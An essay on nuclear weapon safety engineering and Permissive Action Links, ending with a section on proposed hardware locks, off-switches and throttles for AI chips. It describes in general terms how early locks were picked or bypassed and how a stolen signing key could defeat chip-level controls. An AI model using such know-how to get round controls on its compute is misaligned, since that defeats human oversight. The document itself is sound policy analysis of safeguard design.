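# Permissive Action Links and Nuclear Safety Engineering as a Model for AI Safeguards

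## How is a nuclear weapon kept from exploding in an accident?

Nuclear weapon safety engineering means designing a weapon so that an accident cannot cause a nuclear explosion. It developed in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, chiefly at Sandia, the national laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Sandia engineers also created Permissive Action Links (PALs), locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. The idea for such locks goes back at least to a 1958 report by the analyst Fred Iklé. Some people who want safeguards for artificial intelligence now cite both safety engineering and PALs as a model.

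Nuclear weapon designers must meet a requirement they call always/never. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) states that the weapons must always work if the president authorises them and never work otherwise. These two requirements are in tension, because any part that blocks a detonation in an accident might also block an authorised one in a war.

Preventing accidents and preventing unauthorised use require different devices. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by the engineer who led Sandia's first nuclear safety department, reports that Sandia kept safety and use control separate from the start, in both its hardware and its organisation. Electrically, a safety device and a coded lock are both open switches in the arming circuit, but they should close at different times. The lock's switch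 should close soon after authorisation arrives, so that the weapon is ready, while the safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target.

How a weapon fires determines what its safety devices must prevent. In an implosion weapon, ordinary chemical explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or enriched uranium, called the pit. The pit is normally subcritical, meaning too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to sustain itself. The weapon fires when a capacitor discharges into detonators spaced around the explosive. The detonators go off together, and the shock squeezes the pit from all sides until it becomes supercritical and the chain reaction grows exponentially.

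Brewer sorts accidents that could cause this outcome by where the energy comes in. In a "front door" accident, stray power or a fault operates the weapon's own firing equipment. In a "side door" accident, an outside energy source drives the detonators directly. In a "back door" accident, a crash or fire sets off the explosive itself, and the detonators play almost no part.

Crews of early bombers kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and usually inserted it into the bomb only in flight. An accident before then could set off the explosive and perhaps scatter some radioactive material, but could not start a chain reaction. From 1957, sealed-pit weapons, which hold the pit inside the explosive from the factory onwards, replaced these bombs. Wolfgang (2012) explains in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that the new weapons were attractive because they were easier to maintain,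 did not have to be assembled in flight, and could go on missiles. However, every bomber on alert now carried complete weapons.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert lost its right wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out as it broke up. One landed by parachute with little damage, and the other broke apart on impact. Neither exploded. The safeguard that worked was a ready/safe switch, a simple device that interrupts the firing lines until the crew turns it. The physicist Sidney Drell later judged that only a single switch, which stayed off as the aircraft broke up, had prevented a full-yield explosion.

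That gave little protection. Donnell (2011) points out in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft experiences much the same environment as one dropped on purpose, so a device that only senses a fall cannot distinguish between the two. The switches were also fallible. In the slides for his talk, Donnell counts 25 ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error.

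On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs detonated on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, because the explosive and the pit (the bomb's fissile core) were designed so that an explosion spreading from one spot would not squeeze the pit evenly enough to start a runaway chain reaction. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash.

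### One-point safety

A nuclear weapon is one-point safe if, when its high explosive detonates from any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. This has been the required standard since 1968.

Some of the weapons in service around 1959 probably fell well short of that. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the Los Alamos laboratory found out. The United States had suspended nuclear tests in October 1958. The following June, two designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reviewed puzzling results from the last safety tests and concluded that a weapon's behaviour seemed to depend critically on the point where the detonation started. A test that began at a harmless point was therefore weak evidence that the others were safe. This cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that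 had entered service in 1958, and the military halted some production and severely restricted handling.

The computers of the day could not settle the question, and a nuclear test was ruled out. Los Alamos proposed building the weapon's explosive system with too little fissile material for a nuclear reaction, then setting it off at one point. Experimenters would repeat the shot with slightly more fissile material each time, and stop when they detected a reaction that multiplied neutrons but could not yet sustain itself. From that trend they could infer how the real weapon would behave. President Eisenhower approved these "hydronuclear" experiments on the understanding that they were not weapon tests. Los Alamos carried out 35 of them, the first underground at Los Alamos on 12 January 1960. The most energetic released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, and the early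 ones no more than about a thousandth of a pound.

For the first weapon, the results pointed to a safer version that designers happened to have tested at full yield before the moratorium, so the laboratory could refit the stockpile with confidence. Bombs of that type later fell at Palomares. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the refit, a significant nuclear explosion there would have been more than a thousand times as likely. They don't show the calculation, and they also use the report to argue that test bans are dangerous, so the figure is probably best treated as an informed order of magnitude. Another weapon had no tested alternative, and its safe version had to wait until well after testing resumed in 1961.

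Even then, people could argue about what "one in a million" covered. Stevens recounts that by 1967, a detonation starting at one particular point was estimated to have about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. The defence was that an accident had only about a one in 1,000 chance of starting the detonation there, which made the combined chance one in a million. The 1968 wording ruled out this argument by requiring one in a million wherever the detonation starts. Stevens also distrusted multiplying separate guesses, because their errors compound.

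### The W47

The alternative was mechanical safing, in which a physical obstruction keeps the pit from working until a motor removes it during arming. Livermore, the other laboratory that designs nuclear cores, used such a mechanism in the W47, the warhead of the Navy's Polaris submarine missile. By the mid-1960s, faults in the mechanism had left almost no confidence that the warhead would work. Livermore tried for four years to repair it but failed, and all of the Navy's W47 warheads had to be replaced.

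Stevens describes a failure of the earliest mechanical safing device, which was used on a Navy warhead he does not name. A Livermore physicist had designed the device in a hurry. Development tests ran it in ordinary air, but the inside of the finished weapon contained no oxygen, and without oxygen the sliding metal surfaces needed more torque than the spring-wound motor could supply. Engineers discovered this only when they tested weapons drawn from the stockpile. A device meant to prevent accidental detonation had left the Navy with weapons it could not rely on to detonate when intended, and Stevens writes that the Navy did not soon forgive it.

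### One in a million of what?

A typical requirement of the mid-1960s limited the chance of a premature detonation from component failure to one in a million. Stevens's objection was that the number had no unit. (He credits the reasoning to Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department to the Atomic Energy Commission.) If it meant one in a million per weapon, and the country had roughly 10,000 weapons, then the risk for the country was

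10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻², or one in 100.

No official could defend that in public. Sandia's designers, it turned out, had meant one in a million per accident. Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 wrote the units in:

- In normal environments, meaning expected storage, handling and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ per warhead lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, meaning conditions such as fire, crash or lightning in which nobody expects the weapon to work reliably, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ per accident or exposure.

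These Walske criteria apply before launch, or before the weapon receives its first arming signal. Under the first criterion, 10,000 weapons would pose a combined national risk of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. Wolfgang presents the criteria as a reaction to the accidents, including Thule. Stevens dates the discussions to 1967, before Thule, so that accident can at most have sped them up. Walske also wrote in his letter that he understood the change would not add to development time or cost.

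### Why Sandia stopped trusting the numbers

Setting the limits was easier than showing that a weapon met them. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one safety subsystem fails less than once in 1,000 times under a single set of conditions. (At that failure rate, the chance of passing all 700 tests is 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about a half.) Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million times would take about 700,000 tests, each of which may destroy the hardware.

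Calculating the probability of an accident looked no better. Stevens had seen contractors produce fault trees, diagrams that trace how component failures combine to cause a disaster. Their final probabilities were as small as 10⁻¹¹, and no accident record could support them. His department tried a thorough analysis of an unclassified substitute, the wiring of an imaginary electric stove with switching functions like those of an early nuclear weapon. The wiring had far too many potential failure paths to examine, even with Sandia's fastest scientific computer.

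Meanwhile Stan Spray, who ran the department's design safety group, had his team burn, bake and crush weapon components to see what happened. According to Donnell, designers had been assuming, among other things, that soldered joints would come open in an accident and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. The tests showed that neither assumption was reliable. When a fire charred a circuit board, the insulating material could become a conductor and connect circuits meant to be separate. Solder that melted and broke a connection, as intended, could flow back and restore it. By early 1972 the team had found that, within a certain range of temperature and time, designers should expect shorts between circuits in every encapsulated board material it had tested. One damaged board came from the W72 warhead. The factory had built about five W72s by then, and Sandia had production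 stopped, recalled those units and added fuses.

Once a weapon was on fire, its wiring diagram no longer described its actual circuits. Stevens therefore asked for a design whose safety did not rest on probabilistic arguments. He wanted to be able to lay the few safety-critical parts on a table, say how each would behave in an accident, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. The engineers then had to choose a small number of parts whose behaviour followed from basic physical properties, such as a melting point, and arrange the weapon so that those parts determined whether it detonated, rather than work out everything a burning weapon might do.

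I think this is best read as a change in what the numbers are for. They stayed in the requirements, but as targets.

 

Brewer's briefing concedes that standard testing cannot prove that weapons meet the safety requirements, and that Sandia bases its claim of compliance on first principles, limited tests, quality control and expert judgement. A congressional panel reached the same view in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), which calls it physically impossible to confirm the risks quantitatively for all contingencies.

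### Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety

This work produced a design called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). Stevens's department conceived its core in 1969, Sandia had a working system in 1972, and the first weapons with it entered the stockpile in 1977. ENDS combines three principles, which Sandia calls isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

The first safeguard is to isolate the parts that a detonation needs inside an exclusion region, a zone whose metal barriers keep out stray electrical energy. The barrier needs small openings for arming and firing power, and each path is covered by a strong link, a rugged switch that stays electrically open, blocking current, through crashes and fires. In Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, the Sandia manager Marcus Craig compares the firing system to a vault and the strong links to its doors. In the W76-1 submarine warhead, the strong links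 are two shutters, one electrical and one magnetic. Sandia builds them from mechanical parts because these behave more predictably in an accident.

Incompatibility means designing a strong link to respond only to a unique signal, a pattern that no accident or fault is likely to reproduce. Older safing switches responded to a plain 28-volt supply, which a damaged aircraft can easily deliver by mistake. One strong link requires a signal that expresses human intent, and the other requires one that matches the weapon's proper flight path. The fall at Goldsboro might have imitated parts of a bombing run, but a fall cannot supply the signal of human intent.

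Inoperability covers the case in which the strong links fail. The firing path includes a weak link, often a capacitor, that the weapon cannot fire without. The weak link fails permanently under milder conditions than those that would defeat a strong link.

To see how the pieces work together, suppose a vehicle carrying a warhead crashes, its fuel ignites, and a live power line falls across the wreck. The temperatures below come from an example in Donnell's slides.

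1. The crash wrecks the ordinary safety switch that protects the warhead in everyday handling. Current from the power line reaches the warhead, but the barrier keeps it out of the exclusion region, and the strong links stay shut because the current does not carry the unique signals.
2. Heat soaks inwards. At about 300°F (150°C) the weak-link capacitor fails for good. The warhead can no longer store the energy that its detonators need.
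3. The fire goes on. Burning aircraft fuel reaches about 1,000°C, and at about 1,100°F (590°C) a strong link can fail. Current may now get into the exclusion region, where it finds nothing that can fire the detonators.

Sandia's engineers call this the thermal race, and Wolfgang likens it to asking whether a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar will melt first. A fire can heat one side of a weapon much faster than the other, so even a wide gap between the temperatures at which the two links fail may not be enough. In the worst case, a flame heats the strong link while the weak link is still cool, and even then the weak link must fail first.

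ENDS does not stop the explosive in a burning warhead from detonating. If it does detonate, one-point safety has to prevent a nuclear yield, and plutonium may still spread over the countryside. Designers can reduce this risk by using insensitive high explosive. Drell and colleagues report that it takes an impact of 1,200 to 1,300 miles per hour to detonate it, compared with about 100 for the conventional kind. But it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead has to be larger. Partly for that reason, only a quarter of the stockpile had it at the start of 1990. By then 52% had ENDS, after a long campaign by Sandia engineers to refit or retire the older weapons.

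### When two barriers fail together

ENDS meets the one-in-a-million criterion by using two strong links. According to Drell and colleagues, each link fails to keep out stray energy in one accident in 1,000, so both fail in one in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶). Building two such links is much easier than building one device that fails once in a million accidents, but the calculation holds only if the links fail for unrelated reasons.

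Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two independent barriers each fail in one accident in 1,000, so both fail in one accident in a million. Now add a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats both at once, such as a flaw in a material that both contain. Say that it strikes in one accident in 10,000. The total is then

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

or about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times worse than the designer believed. The common cause supplies nearly all of the risk. A third barrier with the same flaw would barely change the total, and neither would making each barrier ten times better.

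So designers put most of their effort into making the barriers different. The methods Brewer lists include separate locations, different materials, different types of energy, different information to open each barrier, and different design teams, with reviewers who look for hidden dependencies between the designs.

The multiplication also assumes that both barriers are in use. The B61-5 bomb was the first weapon with ENDS hardware, and NATO alert forces carried it on ageing F-4 aircraft that had no equipment to send the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force chose a bypass switch on the bomb's case instead, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert with one of their two safety features bypassed.

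## How do Permissive Action Links stop unauthorised use?

In October 1958 Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, completed *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. In it he proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing until they detect the acceleration, free fall or other conditions of a real delivery.

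Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reprints Iklé's later account of his reasoning. Deterrence can ward off a deliberate attack, but it cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman, and in the 1950s a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon with no lock. Iklé recommended having two people in charge of critical controls at all times and putting coded locks on weapons and missiles. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, and he recalled that General Curtis LeMay had all the recommendations carried out. The two-person rule became standard, but until 1977 crews at LeMay's old command, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, could launch Minuteman missiles without a code from outside.

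### Who invented the lock?

The device installed in the weapons seems to have begun as a solution to a safety problem. Stevens, who was not involved and relied on documents and colleagues, writes that Sandia needed something like an environmental sensor for atomic demolition charges, which soldiers put in place by hand, so there was no flight for a sensor to detect. Don Wilkes of Sandia had invented a switch inside the weapon that closed only on receiving a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. In 1960 two of his colleagues described it to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos. That December Agnew toured NATO bases as scientific adviser to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He returned convinced that the switch could address the committee's worries about who controlled the weapons at those bases.

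The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy believed it had prompted the development of PALs. At a closed session (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that Agnew had raised the idea in response to members' concerns, and that the laboratories had then started developing the device. A 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, also traces the locks to the committee's secret report to President Kennedy. Sandia Lab News credits the first PAL to a group under Sandia's Gus Simmons, although in Stevens's account Simmons led the people who tried to defeat later versions. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* calls the origin unclear and says that Iklé did not advance his idea, which is hard to reconcile with his Pentagon briefing.

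Most of these claims are compatible. Iklé has the best claim to the proposal, and Wilkes to the switch, which existed before the committee's tour. The committee got the switch turned into a national programme. If Stevens is right about the demolition charges, Sandia probably developed the device without Iklé's help.

### Why weapons in Europe came first

American law required the United States to keep possession of the nuclear weapons it stationed with allies. Holifield told the 1962 session that this possession had become a fiction. Allied aircraft stood on the runway with American bombs aboard, and American custody was often only nominal. According to an often-repeated story from the tour, Agnew asked a young American sentry what he would do if the foreign pilot of such an aircraft tried to take off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot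 the bomb.

The committee worried about sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, and about what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". It found that staff at one base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the American commander in Paris. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were being prepared.

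American commanders were a concern too. OpEd News' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* reprints summaries of papers that circulated in 1961. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed mechanical and electronic interlocks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that existing arrangements needed no change. John Pender, who reviewed both papers at the State Department, was disturbed by the impression that units in the field would fire their weapons without waiting for the president. He added that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon but would probably remove the main motive for doing so.

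### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had offered him five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, at a cost of about $3 million. Kennedy chose the broadest, which cost about $23 million and was due for completion in August 1964. It covered all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, including those based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Kennedy also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

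Wiesner's memo listed four things that a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before:

- Stop a single psychotic individual. Existing measures already did this in part, and Wiesner thought the new locks would probably be decisive.
- Meet the legal and political requirements for American control. Wiesner left this question to others.
- Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle. He thought the locks would certainly deter this.
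- Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner said that no lock could fully achieve this until engineers developed weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass it.

The order did not cover the bombers and missiles based in the United States. It also provided no lock for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon so small that fitting one was difficult. It did not specify who would hold the codes. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold them, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. He meant this as reassurance, because a weapon whose guard knew the code would be as ready to fire as before, but the lock would then not restrain the guard.

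### From combination locks to coded switches

Some bombs, artillery shells and short-range missiles were hard to fit with coded switches. For these, Wiesner's plan used a mechanical combination lock to cover the socket for an arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Crews would keep many of the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner described the mechanical locks as an interim measure.

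The other weapons got a version of Wilkes's switch. The crew connected a portable controller by cable and entered the code, which closed the switch inside the weapon. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave the work top priority. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists later types, which had longer codes and limited the number of guesses.

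| Type | Code | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Set on a mechanical dial or tumblers | Blocks access to a part needed for arming |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch |
| Category B | 4 digits | Crew can also operate it from the aircraft; later versions lock after a few wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Locks after a few wrong tries |
| Category D | 6 digits, several codes | Locks after a few wrong tries |
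| Category F | 12 digits, several codes | Locks after a few wrong tries |

According to Steven Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), different codes can unlock different groups of weapons, while others disarm a weapon, test the lock or change its code.

To see what the limit on guesses contributes, suppose that a thief has a weapon with a random six-digit code, and that the lock shuts down after ten wrong tries. (The number of tries is invented.) There are 10⁶ possible codes, so the thief's chance of success is

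10 / 10⁶ = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

A thief's chance of guessing a twelve-digit code within the limit on attempts is one in 100 billion. Without the limit, a thief making one attempt a minute could try all million six-digit codes in just under two years, and all 10,000 four-digit codes in about a week.

The first locks revealed information about their codes, which the calculation assumes a lock does not do. Stevens reports that the original switch was noisy, and engineers realised that the sound might reveal the code. Sandia sent a prototype to the National Security Agency, whose specialists tried for about two weeks to pick it and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the inventor, was not satisfied and found a way to pick the code after what Stevens calls highly imaginative experiments. Sandia then made such attacks a regular practice, called "blackhatting", and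 between 1963 and 1965 it also paid two outside firms to attack its candidate designs. However, nobody had specified which threats a lock had to withstand, so there was no standard for a design to meet.

### Why a buried lock is harder to bypass

An intruder who cannot guess the code can try to bypass the lock. If the lock is near the outside of the weapon, the intruder can reach the wires it interrupts on both sides and may be able to reconnect them with a short piece of wire. If the lock is deep inside, the intruder has to dismantle the weapon to find the right wires, working close to high explosive, and then reassemble it well enough to fire.

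Later designs add a barrier that senses tampering. Breaking through it, or entering too many wrong codes, permanently disables the weapon. Even someone with full drawings has to defeat the barrier to reach the lock. Bellovin says that people could bypass early PALs with difficulty, but that the newest type appears impossible to bypass.

How the modern lock works is secret. Bellovin guesses that it controls one of the strong links, but that would break Sandia's rule of keeping safety devices and locks separate.

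Disablement also gave troops a less crude way to keep weapons from an advancing enemy. By 1961 the standard method was to fasten explosive charges to the weapons' casings and blow them up. Stevens watched troops rehearse this at site after site in Europe. He was impressed by their efficiency and only later thought about how much plutonium a real demolition would scatter.

### What the military objected to

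The armed services resented the locks, which implied that the president could not trust them, and had the name changed from Prescribed Action Link to Permissive Action Link. The distrust had some basis. Bellovin quotes a former deputy of General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, who worried that Power was unstable and knew that Power had the means to launch the force.

A more practical complaint was that a lock might keep a weapon from working in a war. Wiesner had reported general agreement that the simple new hardware would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. But Stevens records that the PAL batteries and their chargers began to develop reliability problems in Europe, and that two Sandia engineers went there to help the troops fix them and to calm what he calls extreme resentment. The complaint therefore had some basis, although the faults he describes were in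 the power supplies rather than the locks, and engineers could work on those without redesigning the weapon.

At the 1962 session, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that if an enemy destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, American troops could be left with weapons they had no code to unlock. Holifield agreed. His committee had wanted locks for weapons within reach of foreign forces, and he thought Kennedy's advisers had gone too far by extending the locks to American ships.

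Wiesner's memo contained a partial answer. A code can travel by any channel that can carry an order to fire, and in a crisis the president can release the codes to the field in advance. But a released code no longer stops the people who have it from using the weapon without authorisation, so early release removes the protection when tension is highest. The compromise has not been tested in a war.

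According to Bellovin, the generals eventually came to support Permissive Action Links because the locks gave them more freedom to place battlefield weapons near the front line, with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

### Slow adoption and the eight zeros

The first kits reached Air Force units in Europe about seven months after the money became available. Installation then slowed. Bellovin notes that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs in 1974, and that in 1981 about half of the weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks, the kind Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap 19 years earlier. Missile submarines did not get a comparable control system until the 1990s.

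Kennedy's order did not cover SAC's Minuteman missiles, but his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, believed he had made sure they had locks. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, writes in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that SAC installed the locks but set them all to 00000000. By his account, crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had dialled in any other digit. When Blair told McNamara about the locks, McNamara replied that he was shocked and outraged.

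A decade later a congressional committee asked about the story. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military flatly denied crews had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition pictures a panel with eight thumbwheels and gives their normal setting as 00000000. Its launch checklist has a crew member turn a switch, with no step for entering a code. The 1978 edition adds a step for inserting an unlock code. Between the two editions, according to SAC's official history for 1977, SAC removed the enabling code from the launch control centres so that crews would receive it only with an order to launch.

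SAC's history supports Blair on the important point, that until 1977 a crew already had the code it needed in its own bunker. The denial may still be defensible on a narrow reading, because the 1973 manual describes the switch as releasing a "secure code" to a second panel, so the zeros on the thumbwheels may not technically have been the code.

The reason for the change was mundane. Blair had campaigned for working codes as a protection against terrorists. SAC, however, wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep. The code made up for the missing second person. (Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule.)

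Blair and McNamara both called these devices Permissive Action Links, but the devices were launch controls. The code enabled a missile to accept a launch command from its control centre. It did not lock the warhead, so it would not have stopped someone from setting off a warhead they had removed from its missile.

### What a PAL cannot do

The right code opens a PAL, whatever the reason for entering it. If a president orders a nuclear attack on a whim, the codes go out with the order and the locks open. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) therefore calls for major changes to the launch procedure to constrain a president who tries to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause, and to keep presidents from being rushed into retaliating.

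A PAL does not prevent accidents. A coded switch would have made no difference at Palomares or Thule, and stray current in a burning weapon may enter the circuit beyond the lock. One-point safety and ENDS have to protect against accidents, especially after a crew has entered the code, because the aircraft can still crash.

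## Could AI have its own Permissive Action Link?

People want a PAL for AI for different purposes. Some seek a safeguard that the United States would want its rivals to have too. Others want locks on the chips that train AI models, or protection for the chain of command in armed forces that rely on AI.

### A lock worth sharing with rivals

During the Cold War, an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so American officials had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and later president of RAND, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and defence.

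In 2021, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* similarly urged the government to fund features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming sophisticated autonomous weapons. It added that the United States could share these features with Russia and China where appropriate. In a note, the commission cites PALs as the precedent but acknowledges that AI may have no equivalent. An equivalent would have to make unauthorised or accidental escalation less likely without making the weapon much better at fighting.

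A coded switch comes close to meeting that condition because it adds nothing to a warhead's yield or accuracy, but many AI safety methods do not meet it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers can use it to instil Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. Similarly, they can use a test of whether a model can hack computers to train a model that hacks better.

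Even PALs had some of this problem. American policymakers worried that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which might increase overall risk.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States shared nuclear safeguards, comparing the cases of the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. Ding dates the Soviet case to 1961–63, while NSCAI dates it to the 1970s. The locks involved were so simple that Americans could share the concept and leave the engineering to the Soviets. Later safeguards were much more complex, so a recipient needed detailed help, and engineers on both sides had to trust each other enough to give and accept it. American and Russian weapons engineers built that trust after the Cold War, but it was missing with China and Pakistan. RAND notes that the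 lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour it.

If Ding is right, the prospects for an AI equivalent depend heavily on how complicated it is. A rule such as "no autonomous weapon accepts new targets without a signed order" can spread as an idea, unlike a tamper-resistant chip. RAND advises starting talks with Chinese experts now, mostly about non-technical matters such as incident reporting, which all three of China's existing AI regulations require in some form.

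Pakistan also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch. Buyers of AI chips have the same worry. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold to China, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. The problem is arguably harder for chips, because Pakistan could take the general idea of a PAL and build its own lock, but few countries can build their own advanced chips. Some of the proposals below are also specifically intended to let one party switch off another's chips.

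### Votes on training runs

Companies train the most capable AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. Chips are therefore a more practical place for a lock than software. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and co-authors proposed dividing control of a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. Parties such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body would each hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would begin a job only after every key-holder had signed it. They cite PALs as a precedent, but call the proposal speculative and think that only extreme circumstances might justify it.

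The paper describes PALs as systems that need several authorised people to unlock a weapon. That description fits the procedures around the lock better than the lock itself, which opens for anyone who has the whole code. The two-person rule would be a closer precedent for an AI safeguard that requires several people's authorisation.

Requiring every signature gives each key-holder a veto. An alternative is to let any k of the n key-holders approve a run. A thief would then need k keys to start a forbidden run, and n − k + 1 refusals or lost keys would block a permitted one. If there are five key-holders and all must sign, a thief has to steal five keys, but one refusal or lost key stops everyone's work. If only three must sign, a thief needs three keys, and it takes three refusals or lost keys to block a run. This is a form of the always/never problem, because for a given number of key-holders,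 making forbidden runs harder to start also makes permitted runs easier to block.

The key-holders would also need to know what they were approving, but developers keep many details of a training run secret. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, might help, though they say this needs more research.

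### Three designs for the hardware

Engineers have since designed several hardware-enabled mechanisms, features built into an AI chip to verify or restrict how people use it. The papers describing them mostly argue from computer security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI's possible dangers with those of nuclear technology but does not base its design on PALs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) never mentions PALs, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) compares its approach with the protected areas that ordinary processors use for sensitive data. PALs are still a useful comparison because some of the engineering problems are the same.

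Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this "guarantee processor", which can check what the chip is doing and sign statements about it. By combining statements from many chips, a developer could prove that it had used less than a certain amount of computing to train a model, without revealing the exact amount or the model's design.

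The same hardware can enforce rules as well as report on compliance. It could prevent a developer from training a model above some size without running certain safety tests, or stop a chip from working if it has not installed a firmware update for three months. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. This closely resembles the tamper barrier on a modern PAL.

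Petrie's off-switch does a narrower job. It scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip, and makes each one responsible for some simple operation that the chip cannot do without. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its part of the work.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip.
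3. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. At zero it stops again.

Each licence fits only one random number, so an old licence is useless. The chip stops by default because an "off" command might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded building. A PAL needs its code only when someone prepares the weapon for use, whereas this lock repeatedly needs a new licence for as long as the chip works.

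Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 4 × 10⁸, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them. Petrie designed the system mainly to defeat a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

Those blocks are independent only against someone who attacks them one at a time. A stolen signing key would be a common-cause failure, because it would open every block that accepts it. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing blocks that rely on different kinds of cryptography with some that use none. Sandia's engineers used the same strategy when they gave a warhead's barriers different materials and signals.

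Ma and Forzani object that a complete shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They propose slowing the chip instead by restricting its access to its own fast memory. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, cutting one kind of memory capacity to an eighth reduced performance by 80% while a language model was processing its prompt, but had almost no effect while it was generating the answer. Increasing memory delay eightfold slowed mainly answer generation. Operators could therefore slow one stage without much effect on the other.

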